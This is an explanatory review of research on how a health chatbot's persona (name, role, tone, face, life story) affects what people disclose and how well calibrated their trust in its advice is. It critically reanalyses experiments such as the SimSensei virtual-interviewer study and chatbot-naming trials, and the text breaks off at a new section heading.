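# How named conversational personas affect what people disclose and whom they trust about their health

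## What are a conversational persona, self-disclosure and calibrated trust?

Health chatbots are computer programs that answer questions about symptoms, medicines and treatment in ordinary conversation. The clinic, company or public body that offers one to users (the deployer) has to decide how it will appear to them. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to drink alcohol while on an antidepressant. One version of the service replies with four sentences of advice in a plain text box. Another shows the same four sentences beside a photograph of a smiling woman in a tunic, captioned "Anna, your nurse". The version they see may affect whether they go on to mention how much they drink, and whether they follow the advice.

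A conversational persona is the identity that a chatbot presents: its name, role and manner of speaking, and any face, voice or life story. A deployer can change most of these separately, for example by keeping the name Anna but removing the photograph, or by calling Anna an assistant instead of a nurse. The tone can be clipped or chatty, and the life story can be absent or include a few lines about Anna's own bout of depression. Each of these features is a humanlike cue. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), a review for physicians, lists a human name and informal language among the cues that make a chatbot seem more human, along with less obvious ones such as pausing before a reply, as if someone were typing, or repeating the user's own answer.

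Researchers often change several cues at once, as a "cue package", and then cannot tell which cue caused an effect. Huo, Li and Lin (2026) acknowledge this problem in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*. They showed each of 536 people in China one of two videos about sleep, both labelled as AI-generated. One had a stylised animated presenter who stood almost still. The other ran about 28 seconds longer and had a nearly photorealistic presenter who gestured, greeted the viewer and spoke more directly to them. The second video gave viewers a stronger sense that someone was there, but the experiment cannot show whether the face, the gestures, the greeting or the extra length caused it.

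A chatbot can also have a persona that its designers didn't choose. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual-health chatbot that replied in Urdu, written in Latin letters. Urdu grammar marks the speaker's gender, and the chatbot used feminine forms although its designers hadn't specified a gender. The impression that it was a woman made some users more comfortable asking sensitive questions.

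### What counts as disclosure

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal facts, thoughts or feelings. Research on human relationships, which *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* summarises, describes it by breadth (how much people cover) and depth (how close they come to what they would normally keep private). These can vary independently. For example, a patient may write three long paragraphs about poor sleep and never mention alcohol.

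In health care, disclosures also need to be accurate. Someone who reports six drinks a week when the true figure is twenty has disclosed something private but misled whoever reads it. Psychologists call it impression management when people shape their answers to be seen favourably. Humanlike chatbots may encourage this. Monteith and colleagues note that people sometimes give more socially desirable and less honest answers when such chatbots ask sensitive questions. A persona could therefore lead people to say more but less truthfully, and a word count would measure only the increase in how much they say.

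Disclosure between people is also reciprocal. *Personally speaking* describes it as a voluntary exchange in which each person tends to match the intimacy of what the other reveals. This is the usual reason for giving a chatbot a life story: if Anna reveals something personal, the user might do the same.

How researchers measure disclosure matters as much as how they define it. Some record what people actually say. Others ask people to rate what they would be willing to share, often after a scenario study, in which participants read or imagine a conversation rather than hold one. Reports of the results can blur this difference. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, found that people booking a flight online were more likely to reveal their credit card information to a machine agent than to a human one. But according to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans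 with their private information*, the agent asked for the card details and the 160 participants then reported whether they intended to give them, so the study measured willingness to disclose. Willingness may well predict behaviour, but stating an intention does not carry the risk of handing over the details.

The health-specific evidence is fairly thin on either measure. The conference meta-analysis *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025) started from 2,197 search results and ended with 21 quantitative studies. In *Self-disclosure to conversational AI*, Papneja and Yadav (2024) sort the influences found in the wider literature into five types: the interface, the conversation, the user's characteristics, the context, and the psychological mechanisms in between. A deployer who picks a persona controls part of the interface and the conversation, but not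 the user's history or reason for asking, which may matter more than the name.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust has many definitions. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 experiments and found that 12 did not define trust, while the other 21 drew on nine sources for their definitions. The most common source was Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, an engineering review that treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, so a person who stops drinking because Anna's message advised it has relied on the advice, regardless of how much trust they would report on a questionnaire.

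How much people trust a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. A worried patient at two in the morning is one example. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered their human instructors more credible than AI systems but still turned to the AI more, in part because asking an instructor had social drawbacks. A patient who respects the doctor but is embarrassed to ask could easily do the same. Yet 24 of the 33 experiments in the review by Abramson and colleagues measured trust by self-report alone.

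Calibrated trust is high when the advice deserves it and low when it does not. Whether a high trust score is good therefore depends on how good the chatbot is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes this point in criticizing the common practice of reporting trust as one overall rating, and describes two errors, relying too much on a tool and neglecting one that would have helped. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds a stricter condition from research on industrial automation, that the system's trustworthiness should cause the trust. Researchers usually test calibration by varying the system's reliability and checking whether people's reliance changes with it. They can express the result as the difference between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

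That condition is hard for personas to meet. The name Anna doesn't indicate whether the advice on alcohol is correct, so if it raises trust, it presumably does so for good and bad answers alike. Trust would become more accurate among users who had been too suspicious of a sound service and less accurate among users of a poor one, but the quality of the advice would not have caused the change in either case.

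Trust in the advice is also separate from trust in how the deployer handles what the user types. A patient may think the medical answers are excellent and still suspect that the company sells the transcripts. Chiu and Foote (2026), who interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots such as Replika, borrow a distinction from social media research between horizontal privacy, which concerns the conversation partner, and vertical privacy, which concerns the institution that runs the platform. A friend on a messaging service is a different party from the company that runs it, but a chatbot company both runs the persona and receives everything the user tells it. A friendly persona could raise the user's confidence in the company without changing what the company does with the data, so this trust also needs to be calibrated against the deployer's actual practice.

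### Why the same name could work in opposite directions

The question dates back to the first chatbots. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which played a therapist by turning phrases from users' messages into prompts. It did not understand what they wrote, but it had a human name and a professional role, and users often attributed human qualities to it.

Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford later offered an explanation known as "computers are social actors." In a talk of that title, Nass (1992) reported that experienced computer users judged machines by rules meant for people, such as the rule that praise from others is worth more than self-praise. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) described this as the mindless use of social habits. A cue that resembles a social one is enough to trigger the habit, even if people don't believe that the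 computer has feelings.

A 1994 experiment on politeness became the standard demonstration that people respond socially to computers. A desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Students who rated the teaching on that same computer gave it 5.6 on average, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to the computer. Each group had only ten people. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found no difference (both groups averaged 5.7). Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, but also acknowledges that participants in 2022 may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both.

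This failure counts against the claim that the habit is automatic and permanent. It is weaker evidence about Anna, because the procedure deliberately left out pictures and voices and the computer's text never used the word "I", so the replication tested a machine with almost no persona. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the account will hold for current chatbots, because they are still new and give richer social signals than a desktop computer did. That prediction is reasonable, but it is not a result. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the account, in which people with long experience of talking machines develop separate habits for them. If so, experiments from ten years ago may be a poor guide to people who now talk to a chatbot every day.

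In most versions of the account, the link between cue and habit is social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone rather than a tool. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) covers 233 findings from 152 studies, many of them on virtual reality. A visible picture of the partner usually raised social presence, as did behaviour that showed awareness of the other person, such as nodding at the right moment. Photographic realism had mixed effects.

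Social presence may build rapport. People return friendliness, and they find it harder to ignore a question from a person than from a form. But someone who is present can also disapprove. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, argues that much reluctance to disclose comes from how people expect the other party to react, and that more social presence can make users feel more judged. Cox acknowledges that studies of social presence and disclosure have conflicting results. The social-actors account alone does not predict which of these reactions will be stronger.

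A rival explanation starts from the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut that machines are accurate, impartial and discreet. In Penn State's account of the flight-booking experiment, Sundar suggests that people may trust a machine with private information because they believe machines do not gossip. Only participants who already held the heuristic preferred the machine agent, and their preference was strong. The heuristic also has a negative form, in which machines are rigid and unfeeling. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) built a questionnaire for the concept from three surveys with 1,129 respondents in total. The labels people attached to machines included "expert" and "fair" but also "rigid" and "superfluous".

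One view is that people open up to a chatbot because nobody is there to judge them. Experiments with virtual interviewers test this idea by varying whether participants believe a human is operating the character. If the idea is right, a human name could discourage disclosure. Suppose a chatbot named Anna asks a patient how much they drink. The patient says more if the name creates rapport, but says less or understates the amount if it brings back the fear of disapproval or just makes it less obvious that Anna is a machine. The name might make it easier to open up for a patient who thinks of machines as cold and rigid.

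Users may see a chatbot as both a social partner and a machine at the same time. One person whom Chiu and Foote interviewed called a Replika companion "she", but found it easier to confide in "because she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you".

Together, the two accounts can explain almost any result after the fact. An experiment helps to choose between them only if it also records factors such as whether participants felt judged, how strongly they sensed a partner, and what they believed about machines beforehand. The sensitivity of the question probably matters too, since few people fear disapproval when answering an innocuous one.

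Trust in the advice is ambiguous in the same way. Abramson and colleagues describe an experiment in which warmth led to more trust than competence when the chatbot was humanlike, but less when it was machinelike. A name may therefore change what users look for in an adviser, apart from any effect on how much they trust it.

### Scripted and language-model chatbots

Most of the earlier experiments used scripted agents, whose replies the researchers wrote in advance. In the videos that Huo and colleagues used in 2026, viewers still pressed one of two buttons to play a prerecorded segment. With a script, every participant can receive the same medical content, so the researcher can change only the name. But a scripted agent cannot follow up on what the person has just said, and it is hard to know how far people would confide in one that can. Of the 33 experiments in the review by Abramson and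 colleagues, 13 used simulations or prototypes and 10 used conversational AI.

Current health chatbots mostly run on language models, which generate each reply as they go, and the deployer creates the persona largely through written instructions to the model. An instruction to answer as "Anna, a nurse" may change the length and warmth of the replies, the follow-up questions and even the advice. A researcher who compares Anna with an unnamed version may therefore mistake the combined effect of these differences for the effect of the name. The researcher can check the transcripts for such differences, or avoid them by keeping the text of the answers identical and changing only the label above them.

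The unnamed version is no longer a neutral baseline either. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) notes that developers tune language models towards polite, empathetic and validating language. An unnamed model in 2026 may therefore sound more like a person than a named character did in a scripted experiment in 2015, and adding a name may have less effect than the older studies suggest. A live model's advice also varies in quality from one reply to the next, whereas a script lets the researcher decide in advance which answers are wrong. This variation makes calibration harder to measure, and it means that one good answer gives a patient only limited evidence about the quality of the next.

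## Do people tell a machine more than they tell a person?

Researchers were asking this question about computer questionnaires decades before health chatbots became common. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. Each had compared what people disclosed on a computer with what they disclosed on paper or to an interviewer. On average people disclosed more on the computer, by 0.33 standard deviations. That figure fell to 0.21 when Weisband and Kiesler left out six studies with extreme results. (By the usual convention an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.)

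The effect was 0.62 when the computer replaced a face-to-face interview, but only 0.20 when it replaced a paper form. It was also larger for sensitive questions (0.35, against 0.16 for the rest) and when the people answering were medical or psychiatric patients. These results fit the idea that people hold back when someone might judge them. A paper form already removes the interviewer, so replacing it with a computer gains little.

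The effect also shrank over time. It was 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 and 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991, and in the last three years covered it was significantly lower than either. Weisband and Kiesler had predicted a decline as people became used to computers and more aware of the risks of confiding in them. But students, whom they expected to know computers better, did not show a smaller effect than other adults, so familiarity may not explain the decline.

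These results concern forms, and a form does not sympathise or ask a follow-up question, as a chatbot such as Anna might.

### Believing that nobody is watching

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tried to isolate what makes people guarded with a human interviewer. Human interviewers build rapport, which should make people say more, but people may hold back because another person is in the room or because they believe someone is following their answers and judging them. Gratch and colleagues kept rapport and physical presence the same for everyone and varied only that belief.

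Every participant talked aloud with the same on-screen character, part of a system called SimSensei. The character was named Ellie, according to the University of Southern California's announcement of the research, *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014). Ellie began with small talk ("Where are you from originally?"), moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with pleasant topics such as what the person was most proud of. The character nodded, smiled and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that".

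Beforehand, the experimenter told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character, Ellie. The others heard that Ellie was like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose from a set of prerecorded questions. Both groups heard that the system preserved their anonymity. The researchers independently varied who actually controlled Ellie, so a participant who believed she was automatic might have been talking to a hidden operator. This let them distinguish the effect of the belief from the effect of how well Ellie performed.

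The team recruited 239 adults through the classified-advertisement site Craigslist. They excluded 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had found out who the participant believed was controlling Ellie, along with everyone who later gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled her. That left 154 people, 77 for each belief. The automated system failed in nine of those sessions, leaving 145 people, 11 of whom did not complete the questionnaire on fear.

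By subtraction, 64 people, more than a quarter of those recruited, must have failed the question about who was in control. Dropping them makes sense in a test of belief, but the results then describe people who accepted what the experimenter said. Removing participants after random assignment can also leave two groups that differ in more than what they believed about who was in control.

After the interview, participants rated how much they had feared that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings or otherwise think badly of them. Those who believed a computer controlled Ellie scored 16.54 on average, and those who believed a person did scored 18.61 (p = 0.03). On a second questionnaire, which measures impression management indirectly, the scores were 56.29 and 59.76 (p = 0.05). Whether a computer or a person actually controlled Ellie had no detectable effect on either score, even though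 the automated version made more mistakes and participants rated it as less usable.

The article reports an effect on fear of 0.75 standard deviations, which would be large, but its other figures suggest the effect was about half that size. For two groups of about equal size, the standardised difference is roughly 2 × √(F/df), where F is the test statistic and df its residual degrees of freedom. With the reported F(1,130) = 4.90, that is 2 × √(4.90/130), or about 0.39. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 5.4, which makes the gap of 2.07 points about 0.38 standard deviations. For impression management, the same formula gives 0.33, close to the published 0.37.

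It is also somewhat unclear what the fear score means. People who think the interviewer is a program may deny fearing its opinion simply because a program doesn't have one, which would lower the score without changing what they were prepared to say. This objection applies less to the impression-management score, because its questions are not about the interviewer. But neither questionnaire recorded what people said to Ellie, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of disclosure.

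A companion article in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* partly filled this gap. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that an outside observer rated how willing each person was to disclose when answering sensitive questions such as "How close are you to your family?" People who believed that only a computer was listening received higher ratings. They also showed more intense sadness in the video recordings. These measures are closer to behaviour than a questionnaire is. But the article covers the same 239 recruits, so it is a second analysis of one experiment, not a replication. An observer's rating of how open someone seems also doesn't show whether the answers are true.

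In the experiment, the "human" was an unseen stranger listening from another room. One participant complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." That is a natural reaction to an eavesdropper, but we can't infer from it how the same person would behave with a family doctor. The participants were members of the public who had answered an advertisement, and none of them spoke to a doctor or nurse. The experiment therefore did not test the claim Abrams's announcement used to sum up the research, that patients are more willing to disclose to virtual humans than to actual ones. For a service like Anna, the closest equivalent to the unseen listener would be telling users that a member of staff is reading the conversation as they type.

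Ellie also had the same name, face and manner in both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have disclosed more or less to a less humanlike character. It does show that people can feel relatively unobserved while talking to something with a human name and a sympathetic expression, as long as they believe it is automated.

### Soldiers, a form and a virtual interviewer

If people disclose more simply because they are talking to a machine, a computer form should work as well as Ellie. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) compares the two among members of the US military. Service members have a reason to hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, because the official health assessment after a deployment goes on their record and they may worry about future postings or security clearances.

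The first sample was Colorado National Guard members back from a year in Afghanistan. Of 29 volunteers, 24 completed everything without technical trouble. Each answered three questions about symptoms on the official form, then on an anonymous computer version, and then in a conversation with the virtual interviewer. They reported an average of 0.25 symptoms out of three on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 in the interview. Anonymity alone made almost no difference, although a real effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 24.

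Lucas and colleagues attribute the interviewer's advantage over the anonymous form to rapport, but the wording also differed. The question on the form was whether a horrible experience had left the person "constantly on guard, watchful, or easily startled" in the past month. The interviewer asked about "any times recently when you felt jumpy or easily startled", which fits many more people.

For the second sample, of 126 service members and veterans, the researchers also used the interviewer's wording on the anonymous form. The gap then narrowed to an average of 1.21 symptoms reported to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The gap was clear only among people with milder symptoms on a separate checklist, who reported 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. Those with more severe symptoms reported about 1.9 either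 way.

Lucas and colleagues suggest that a virtual interviewer could find people whom ordinary screening misses. They may be right, but the additional symptoms could have more mundane explanations. Someone who ticks almost nothing on a three-item form has little room to report fewer symptoms the second time. The anonymous form always came before the interview, so participants had already had a chance to think about the questions. The form also required a yes or no, while the interviewer invited people to talk and two coders then decided whether the answer amounted to a yes. Neither study checked the answers against a clinical diagnosis, so the additional symptoms may have been ones the form missed or minor experiences that a clinician would not count.

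Both studies compared one machine with another, so they don't show whether soldiers would tell a conversational character more than they would tell a person. They do support the idea that such a character can get at least some people to disclose more than a form does.

### Experiments in which the human did better

Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, expected people to disclose more to a chatbot than to a person but found the opposite. They ran a scenario study with 373 adults from the research platform Prolific, who imagined consulting someone about their mental health. All received the same transcript, which ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group saw it as a phone chat with a doctor, "Dr. Johnny Doe", who had a human icon. Another saw it as a phone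 chat with "MindGuideBot", which had a machine icon and an explicit AI label. A third group saw no picture and imagined a face-to-face visit.

Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the face-to-face visit, 4.23 for the doctor's chat and 3.85 for the chatbot. The gap between the visit and the chatbot was about 0.59 standard deviations, larger than the corrected SimSensei effect and in the opposite direction.

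However, most of this gap may have little to do with replacing the doctor with a machine. Willingness fell by 0.55 from the face-to-face doctor to the doctor on a phone, and by a further 0.37 from the doctor on a phone to the bot. The second drop was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.83). Yet Alsaad and colleagues conclude in their practical advice that patients disclose less to chatbots than to human providers, whether face to face or on a phone.

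Participants' beliefs about whom they were chatting with weaken the comparison further. The MindGuideBot group agreed strongly that they had chatted with a machine (5.92 out of 7), but the Dr. Johnny Doe group also tended to agree (5.12). The script may have sounded automated, or people may now expect medical chat windows to be bots. Either way, the two chat conditions did not cleanly separate a human from a machine. The drop from the visit to the doctor's chat could therefore reflect the move to a screen, a suspicion that the doctor was not real, or both.

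Alsaad and colleagues also asked how uninhibited people felt and found no significant difference between the groups. They infer that distrust of medical AI outweighs any freedom from judgement. This is plausible, but they did not measure trust or concern about privacy, and their discussion refers to a mediation analysis that does not appear in the results. The scales for feeling uninhibited and for willingness were also highly correlated (0.88), so participants may have treated the two as nearly the same question.

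Other ratings show a similar pattern. *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* compared disclosure to a human doctor, a doctor assisted by AI and an AI system alone. Scores were highest for the human doctor and lowest for the AI alone. They were also lower in psychiatry than in the other medical disciplines. The AI still scored below the human doctor in psychiatry, where the gap should have closed if people wanted the privacy of talking to a machine about their most stigmatised problems.

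These findings come from ratings, but people have also written more in real exchanges when a chatbot was labelled human. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, had participants hold two short conversations with chatbots, one introduced as a chatbot and the other as a human. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that the 22 participants met both "Chatbot D12" and "Sam", supposedly a human research assistant, in random order. Both were the same program with the same script, which asked about physical health, work, social life and personal goals.

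People wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, but most of them suspected that both were bots. Laban told Dolan that the effect therefore came from how the researchers introduced the chatbot, not from a successful deception. This looks like the mindless social habit that Nass and Moon described. The researchers recognise that participants may instead have guessed what the experiment was about and cooperated. Every participant met both versions, so the purpose was not hard to guess.

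The introduction changed the name, the job and the claim to be human together, so experiments that use a human name without any claim to be human are a better test of the name itself. Sam also did not do better than D12 on every measure. Participants expressed more emotion, both positive and negative, in their answers to D12 and rated it as slightly friendlier. They did not trust one significantly more than the other.

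*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that avoided some of these problems, although it was not about health. Students in Germany exchanged written answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner they could not see. Either a human or a language model had written the partner's replies in advance. As in the SimSensei experiment, the researchers varied who participants believed the source was independently of who or what it really was. Among 334 students who answered the more personal questions, those who thought the partner was an AI felt less close to it (3.72 against 4.17 on a nine-point scale) and wrote shorter answers. Closeness grew during the exchange under both labels.

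Kleinert and colleagues interpret the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation. This suggests that the machine label has a drawback the SimSensei team did not look for. People may feel safe with a machine and still not bother to give it a long reply. However, Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems, so their participants may have had less to hide than many patients do.

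### Why the results disagree

There may be little real disagreement between studies to explain. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined experiments that compared a human partner with an artificial one doing the same task equally well. They found no significant difference in self-disclosure, and a Bayesian analysis strongly supported there being none. The disclosure results also did not vary significantly between studies. When the true average difference is near zero and samples are small, some experiments will find more disclosure to the machine and others more to the human by chance.

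Chance is unlikely to be the full explanation. The meta-analysis covered 146 studies of 23 responses, but a response needed only five studies to qualify, so the disclosure estimate may rest on few experiments. When there are few studies, a test for variation between them easily misses real differences. The included research also ranged well beyond health and ended in 2024. The experiments described above differ in several ways that could plausibly reverse the result.

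| Experiment | Conversation | Machine compared with | Main measure | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Real, spoken | A hidden human operator | Fear and impression management | Operator (more guarded) |
| Lucas and colleagues | Real, spoken | A form | Symptoms reported | Virtual interviewer |
| Alsaad and colleagues | Imagined | A doctor, by chat or in person | Willingness to disclose | Doctor in person |
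| Warren-Smith and colleagues | Real, written | A supposed research assistant | Words written | Supposed human |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Real, written | A supposed fellow participant | Closeness and answer length | Supposed human |

People may favour humans when they imagine a conversation but machines when they actually have one. Someone filling in a questionnaire about MindGuideBot can draw only on a general opinion of medical AI. They feel neither the embarrassment of answering a question about hallucinations nor the relief that no human heard the answer. Most participants presumably had no hallucinations to admit to. People who have used such systems often mention that relief. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of a system for changing health habits, users described telling it about anxiety, stress and the death of a relative. One felt comfortable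 "because it is not an actual person".

But this can't be the main explanation, because the participants who wrote more to Sam, and those who wrote less under an AI label, were in real exchanges. The field study is also limited because its users compared the system with friends from memory, and nobody recorded what they would have told a friend.

Which human the machine is compared with seems to matter more. Telling a person something private risks disapproval, but it may also bring help, sympathy or a sense that the effort was worthwhile. Ellie's hidden operator could disapprove but offer hardly any of these benefits, since participants knew that the operator could only pick from prerecorded replies. A doctor can investigate a hallucination and prescribe something for it. A research assistant who asks about work and hobbies poses little threat, so participants had little to fear from talking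 to a person, and politeness may have produced longer answers. If this explanation is right, a machine has an advantage over a person who can judge but cannot help, and loses it when the person can help a great deal. Weisband and Kiesler found a larger effect when they compared computers with interviewers than with paper, which is consistent with the first part of this explanation. But no experiment has yet varied the risk of disapproval and the prospect of help separately, so the explanation remains a guess that fits the results.

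It would also explain why it matters what patients would do without Anna. A chatbot may reduce disclosure for a patient who would otherwise see a trusted doctor that afternoon. This may not apply to a patient who would otherwise tell no one, and none of these experiments had a condition in which people could keep the matter to themselves.

The date of an experiment could matter too. In 2014, few participants would have had a long conversation with a machine before. By 2026, many people use chatbots daily and may associate them with companies that collect data, which is one of the reasons Alsaad and colleagues give for their result. The decline that Weisband and Kiesler found is a precedent for such a change over time. Yet some recent participants still say that a machine feels less judgemental. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of the 15 people interviewed by a language model said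 that they felt more at ease, or opened up more readily, with nobody watching or assessing them. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) asked people about finances, crime and violence by phone, and most said afterwards that they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one. That majority includes everyone who had no preference, however, and in the first wave of the survey nobody preferred the AI.

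What people disclose may also change as they keep using a system. Almost all the evidence comes from single conversations, but Gratch and colleagues cite a doctoral dissertation by Vardoulakis that looked at repeated use. Patients who dealt with an animated character over time gave increasingly flattering accounts of themselves, while those using a text-based system gave less flattering ones. If that is common, people could find a persona easy to talk to at first and later want to impress it.

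Differences in what the experiments call "disclosure" may explain their conflicting results as much as anything else does. Fear of judgement can fall while answers become shorter. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, some participants gave shallower answers when they felt no obligation to a human listener, while others felt freer to share. In a single experiment, Warren-Smith and colleagues found that participants used more words with Sam but expressed more emotion with D12, so the human label increased disclosure when measured by word count and decreased it when measured by emotion.

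None of these experiments measured accuracy, the most useful outcome for a clinic. Measuring it would require checking what people said against an independent record, such as a blood test or a pharmacy's refill data.

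## Does a human name or a personal story make people say more?

People in the experiment by Warren-Smith and colleagues wrote more to "Sam" than to "Chatbot D12", but the researchers had told them that Sam was a human research assistant. Liu, Xu and Yao (2023), in *Can you tell me about yourself?*, tested the same name without that claim. They recruited 381 adults through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each a screenshot of a sample chat. The chatbot's name was "Sam", "Assistant No.1" or "Chatbot". Some participants read that it provided professional health advice, and others that it provided companionship and social support. The dialogue and visual design were the same in every version.

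Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to share 20 kinds of personal information, including their address, weight and mental status, if the chatbot needed it for a personalised service. The name made no detectable difference (F = 0.08, p = 0.93). Judging from the published figures, the three groups' average ratings were within about 0.11 points of each other.

The chatbot's purpose mattered more than its name. Willingness to disclose averaged 6.49 for health advice and 5.91 for companionship (p = 0.014), a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. The name made no difference in either setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that people see a more concrete benefit in disclosing to a health adviser, or that they feel more social pressure with a companion.

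The experiment could have missed a small effect. After Liu and colleagues excluded 82 people who failed an attention check, 299 remained, or about 100 per name. With n people in each of two groups, a test at the usual 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. For 100 people per group, that is 0.4 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on this scale. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would have reached significance less than a third of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 400 people per name.

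The averages were close, so the name is unlikely to have a large effect on stated willingness. Even if two names differed by 0.11 points in the sample, a rough 95% confidence interval would extend only to about 0.66 points, or a third of a standard deviation. A small effect is still possible, perhaps even one as large as the effect of the chatbot's purpose.

The attention check asked people to recall the chatbot's name, so the analysis covered only those who had noticed it. This should have made an effect easier to find than in a real service, where some users never notice the name and are presumably unaffected by it.

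The names also didn't change how human the chatbot seemed. Liu and colleagues treat this as a weakness, because an experiment in which "Sam" seems no more human than "Chatbot" can't show whether seeming human affects disclosure. This is a fair objection to using the study to test the social-actors theory, but a deployer deciding whether to call a chatbot Anna wants to know what the name does by itself, and here it did very little. The main limitation is that participants only read a short chat, and a name might matter more to someone who uses the service every week.

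Earlier research had seemed more favourable to human names. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ischen and colleagues (2019) in which people had fewer privacy concerns about a chatbot with a human name, a cartoon picture and casual language. Because these three features were combined, the picture or the language may have produced the whole effect. Liu and colleagues also cite Araujo's *Living up to the chatbot hype* (2018), but it examined how humanlike cues affect people's perceptions of a chatbot and the company behind it, not disclosure.

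### More serious problems, less detail

In *How Personification and Interactivity Influence Stress-Related Disclosures to Conversational Agents* (2018), Sannon, Stoll and colleagues asked 441 people to describe a recent stressful experience to a survey, a plain chatbot or a personified chatbot, and then coded the responses. Both chatbots were interactive, so a difference between them should come from the persona.

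People told the personified chatbot about more financial problems and more chronic problems than they reported in the survey or to the plain chatbot, but they told it about fewer problems at home. They were also twice as likely to give it answers with very little detail.

Whether the persona helped therefore depends on what one measures. Many people keep money troubles and long-running problems to themselves, so choosing to mention them looks like greater openness. But a clinician can't do much with an answer like "money, for years" unless someone asks a follow-up question.

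The persona may also have made answers shorter by changing which problem people chose to describe. Someone who describes a row at home has an incident to recount, while a chronic problem is easy to sum up in a few words. Comparing people who described the same kind of problem would help to separate these explanations. Sannon and colleagues call their study exploratory, and it covered several outcomes, so one or two of the differences could also be due to chance.

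### Tone

A chatbot can sound like a person without having a person's name. *Talking Like a Human* (Kumar, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, compared two mental-health chatbots whose replies came from the language model Llama 4. One was formal and direct. The other used small talk, humour, emojis and informal language, and paused before replying as if it were typing. Thirty people went through three scripted scenarios in which they only imagined answering personal questions, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to answer each one.

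Willingness averaged 3.69 with the chatty version and 2.83 with the formal one. The gap was large, about 0.8 standard deviations, but with 15 people per group the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.5 standard deviations. Kumar had calculated beforehand that the design needed 204 participants. The p-value was 0.040, above the stricter threshold of 0.017 that Kumar had set because the thesis tested three hypotheses.

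Unlike the names in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the change of style clearly made the chatbot seem more human (3.48 against 2.35 out of 5). This suggests that people judge how human a chatbot is more by how it talks than by the label above its messages. The comparison is loose, since the two experiments used different scales and different kinds of participants. The chatty version, unlike the formal one, also adapted its replies to how willing participants said they were and how sensitive they found the question, so some of the benefit may have come from responsiveness rather than from emojis or jokes.

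Kumar had expected a humanlike style to reduce disclosure on sensitive questions. Of the earlier studies the thesis reviews, two found that such a style increased disclosure about shopping and academic services, two found that it reduced disclosure about alcohol and personal finance, and one on course evaluations found no effect. But in Kumar's data, the chatty version's advantage was at least as large on the most sensitive questions (3.49 against 2.56) as on the least sensitive (3.76 against 3.02). The sample was far too small to settle the question. Most participants were under 26, and Kumar recruited some through personal networks.

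*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a more formal style may encourage people to disclose in a health setting. For example, a patient asking about a sexually transmitted infection may well prefer a chatbot that doesn't joke.

### Chatbots that talk about themselves

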